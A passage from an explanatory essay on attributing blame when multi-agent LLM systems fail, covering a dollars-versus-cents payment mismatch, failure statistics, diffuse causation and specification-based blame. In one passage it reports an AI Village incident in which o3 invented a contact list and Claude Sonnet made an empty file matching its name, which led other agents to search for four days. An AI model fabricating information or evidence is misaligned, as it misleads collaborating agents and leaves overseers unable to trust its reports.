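In the middle column, the corrected request leads to the right payment. The writer then reads the report of 480 as $4.80, concludes that $475.20 is missing and asks for 47520. The payment agent sends $47,520, which brings the total to the same amount as before.

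This happens because the writer stops only when the reported figures add up to 48000, and the payment agent reports dollars. Forcing the first transfer to be $480 leads to the same total. Each of these changes leaves the team reward at 0, so a method that tests them one at a time assigns no blame. A re-run that stopped three steps after the corrected request would be even worse, because it would end just before the second transfer and the repair would appear to have worked.

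Requiring a unit in every message works because the rule applies to both the request and the report. Telling the writer to use dollars throughout would work for the same reason. The developer needs a change that stays in force, whether in the format or in an agent's instructions.

Shared memory can similarly make an error persist. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

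Nobody re-ran the incident, so it is unclear which change would have ended the search. A natural candidate is to label every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Reid and colleagues suggest this among other changes, but don't regard any of them as a clean fix.

### How common these failures are

Cemri and colleagues produced the most widely cited figures. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 percent of failures across 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, and 36.9 percent in a subset of 210 traces.

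The share of failures that lie between agents is probably smaller than 32.3 percent. In 13.2 points of that figure, an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, which arguably concerns only one agent, and excluding those cases leaves 19.1 points. But some connection failures may be counted in another category, since a missing rule about units could fall under system design. The traces also came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and the proportions may be different for current ones.

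A second estimate comes from the Dify and Coze failures, where language-model and agent nodes were the root cause in over half of the cases and nodes that control routing and logic were the second most common. About 45 percent of the control-node failures became visible at a different node, compared with roughly 40 percent for agent nodes. A developer who starts debugging where the failure appears will therefore often start at the wrong node.

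Newer taxonomies have moved away from giving each failure one cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes interact. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that the same symptom can come from the model, the orchestration, a tool, the infrastructure or a combination. Multiple labels describe failures more accurately, but they make it harder to state what share of failures comes from the connections between agents.

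### Failures with no decisive step

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why it can be impossible to tell which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to recognize in a complete record. The third reason, which they call diffuse causation, is that no decisive step exists because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They conclude that in this case the outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

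For example, ten agents might pass a cost estimate from one to the next. Each is allowed to add a safety margin of up to 3 percent, and each adds 2 percent. The final figure is about 22 percent too high, and the team fails if it is more than 15 percent too high. Removing one agent's margin still leaves an error of about 20 percent. At least three agents would have to drop their margins to prevent the failure, and any three would do. Difference rewards give every agent 0, and the Shapley value gives each of them −0.1. DCFA would select one agent, but only because it breaks ties in favor of the earliest.

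No single step was decisive in this failure, but a rule limiting the combined margin to 10 percent would have prevented it. Reid and colleagues' conclusion that only the group is responsible therefore depends on considering only agents as possible causes. Some diffuse failures may have no such rule either. Reid and colleagues describe teams whose shared vocabulary gradually drifts away from the facts, without an initial error or any single wrong decision. Periodic checks against an outside source might only slow this drift.

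### Where the list of components ends

Once rules and missing safeguards count as components, a developer can blame almost anything. A human reviewer would have caught the $48,000 transfer, so the absence of a reviewer gets a difference reward of −1. The absence of a second reviewer and the division of dollars into cents also get −1.

A longer list also changes the scores of the parts already on it. With dollars as the default, the writer and the message format had Shapley values of −0.5 each. If the developer adds one missing reviewer to the list, each of the three parts gets −0.33. With a second missing reviewer, each of the four gets −0.25, so the writer's blame has halved although the run is the same.

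One reply is to list only parts that someone can change and for which a specification defines correct behavior. The first condition removes the currency from the list. It also makes the list depend on who is asking, because a company can't rewrite the bank's payment agent. The second condition has a long history in research on safety-critical systems. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) starts from a single trace and a formal specification of each component, including its timing. The related *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* compares the failure with what would have happened if a component had behaved correctly. The specification supplies the default action, so a missing reviewer belongs on the list only if some rule required a review.

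This works when the specification covers the connection, although the wording then decides who is at fault in the mismatch failure.

| What the specification requires | What broke it |
|---|---|
| All amounts are in dollars | The writer |
| Amounts without a unit are in cents | The payment agent |
| A program rejects amounts without a unit | The program |
| Nothing about units | Nothing |

The reply fails in the original case, shown in the last row. The payment went wrong because nobody had written a rule about units, and the lack of a rule is also why the restricted list excludes the message format. A general rule could require whoever connects two agents to define the units they use. The team's designer would be at fault under this rule only if it had been in force at the time. Writing it afterward and applying it to the old run would be another arbitrary default.

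The free-text format, like an agent, can count as a cause of the failed payment without being at fault. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) also separates causation from blame, and lists intention and the ability to choose among the further criteria for blame. Consistent with this distinction, Reid and colleagues advise organizations to decide in advance who is accountable for a system, so that someone has the job of repairing it even when no decisive agent can be found.

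That person still has to choose a repair, since a form that requires a unit and a human reviewer would each have prevented the transfer. Both changes score the same when the failed run is replayed, so the choice has to rest on each repair's cost and its effect on other recorded runs, including successful ones. The form costs almost nothing per invoice, while a reviewer has to read every invoice but might also catch a wrong account.
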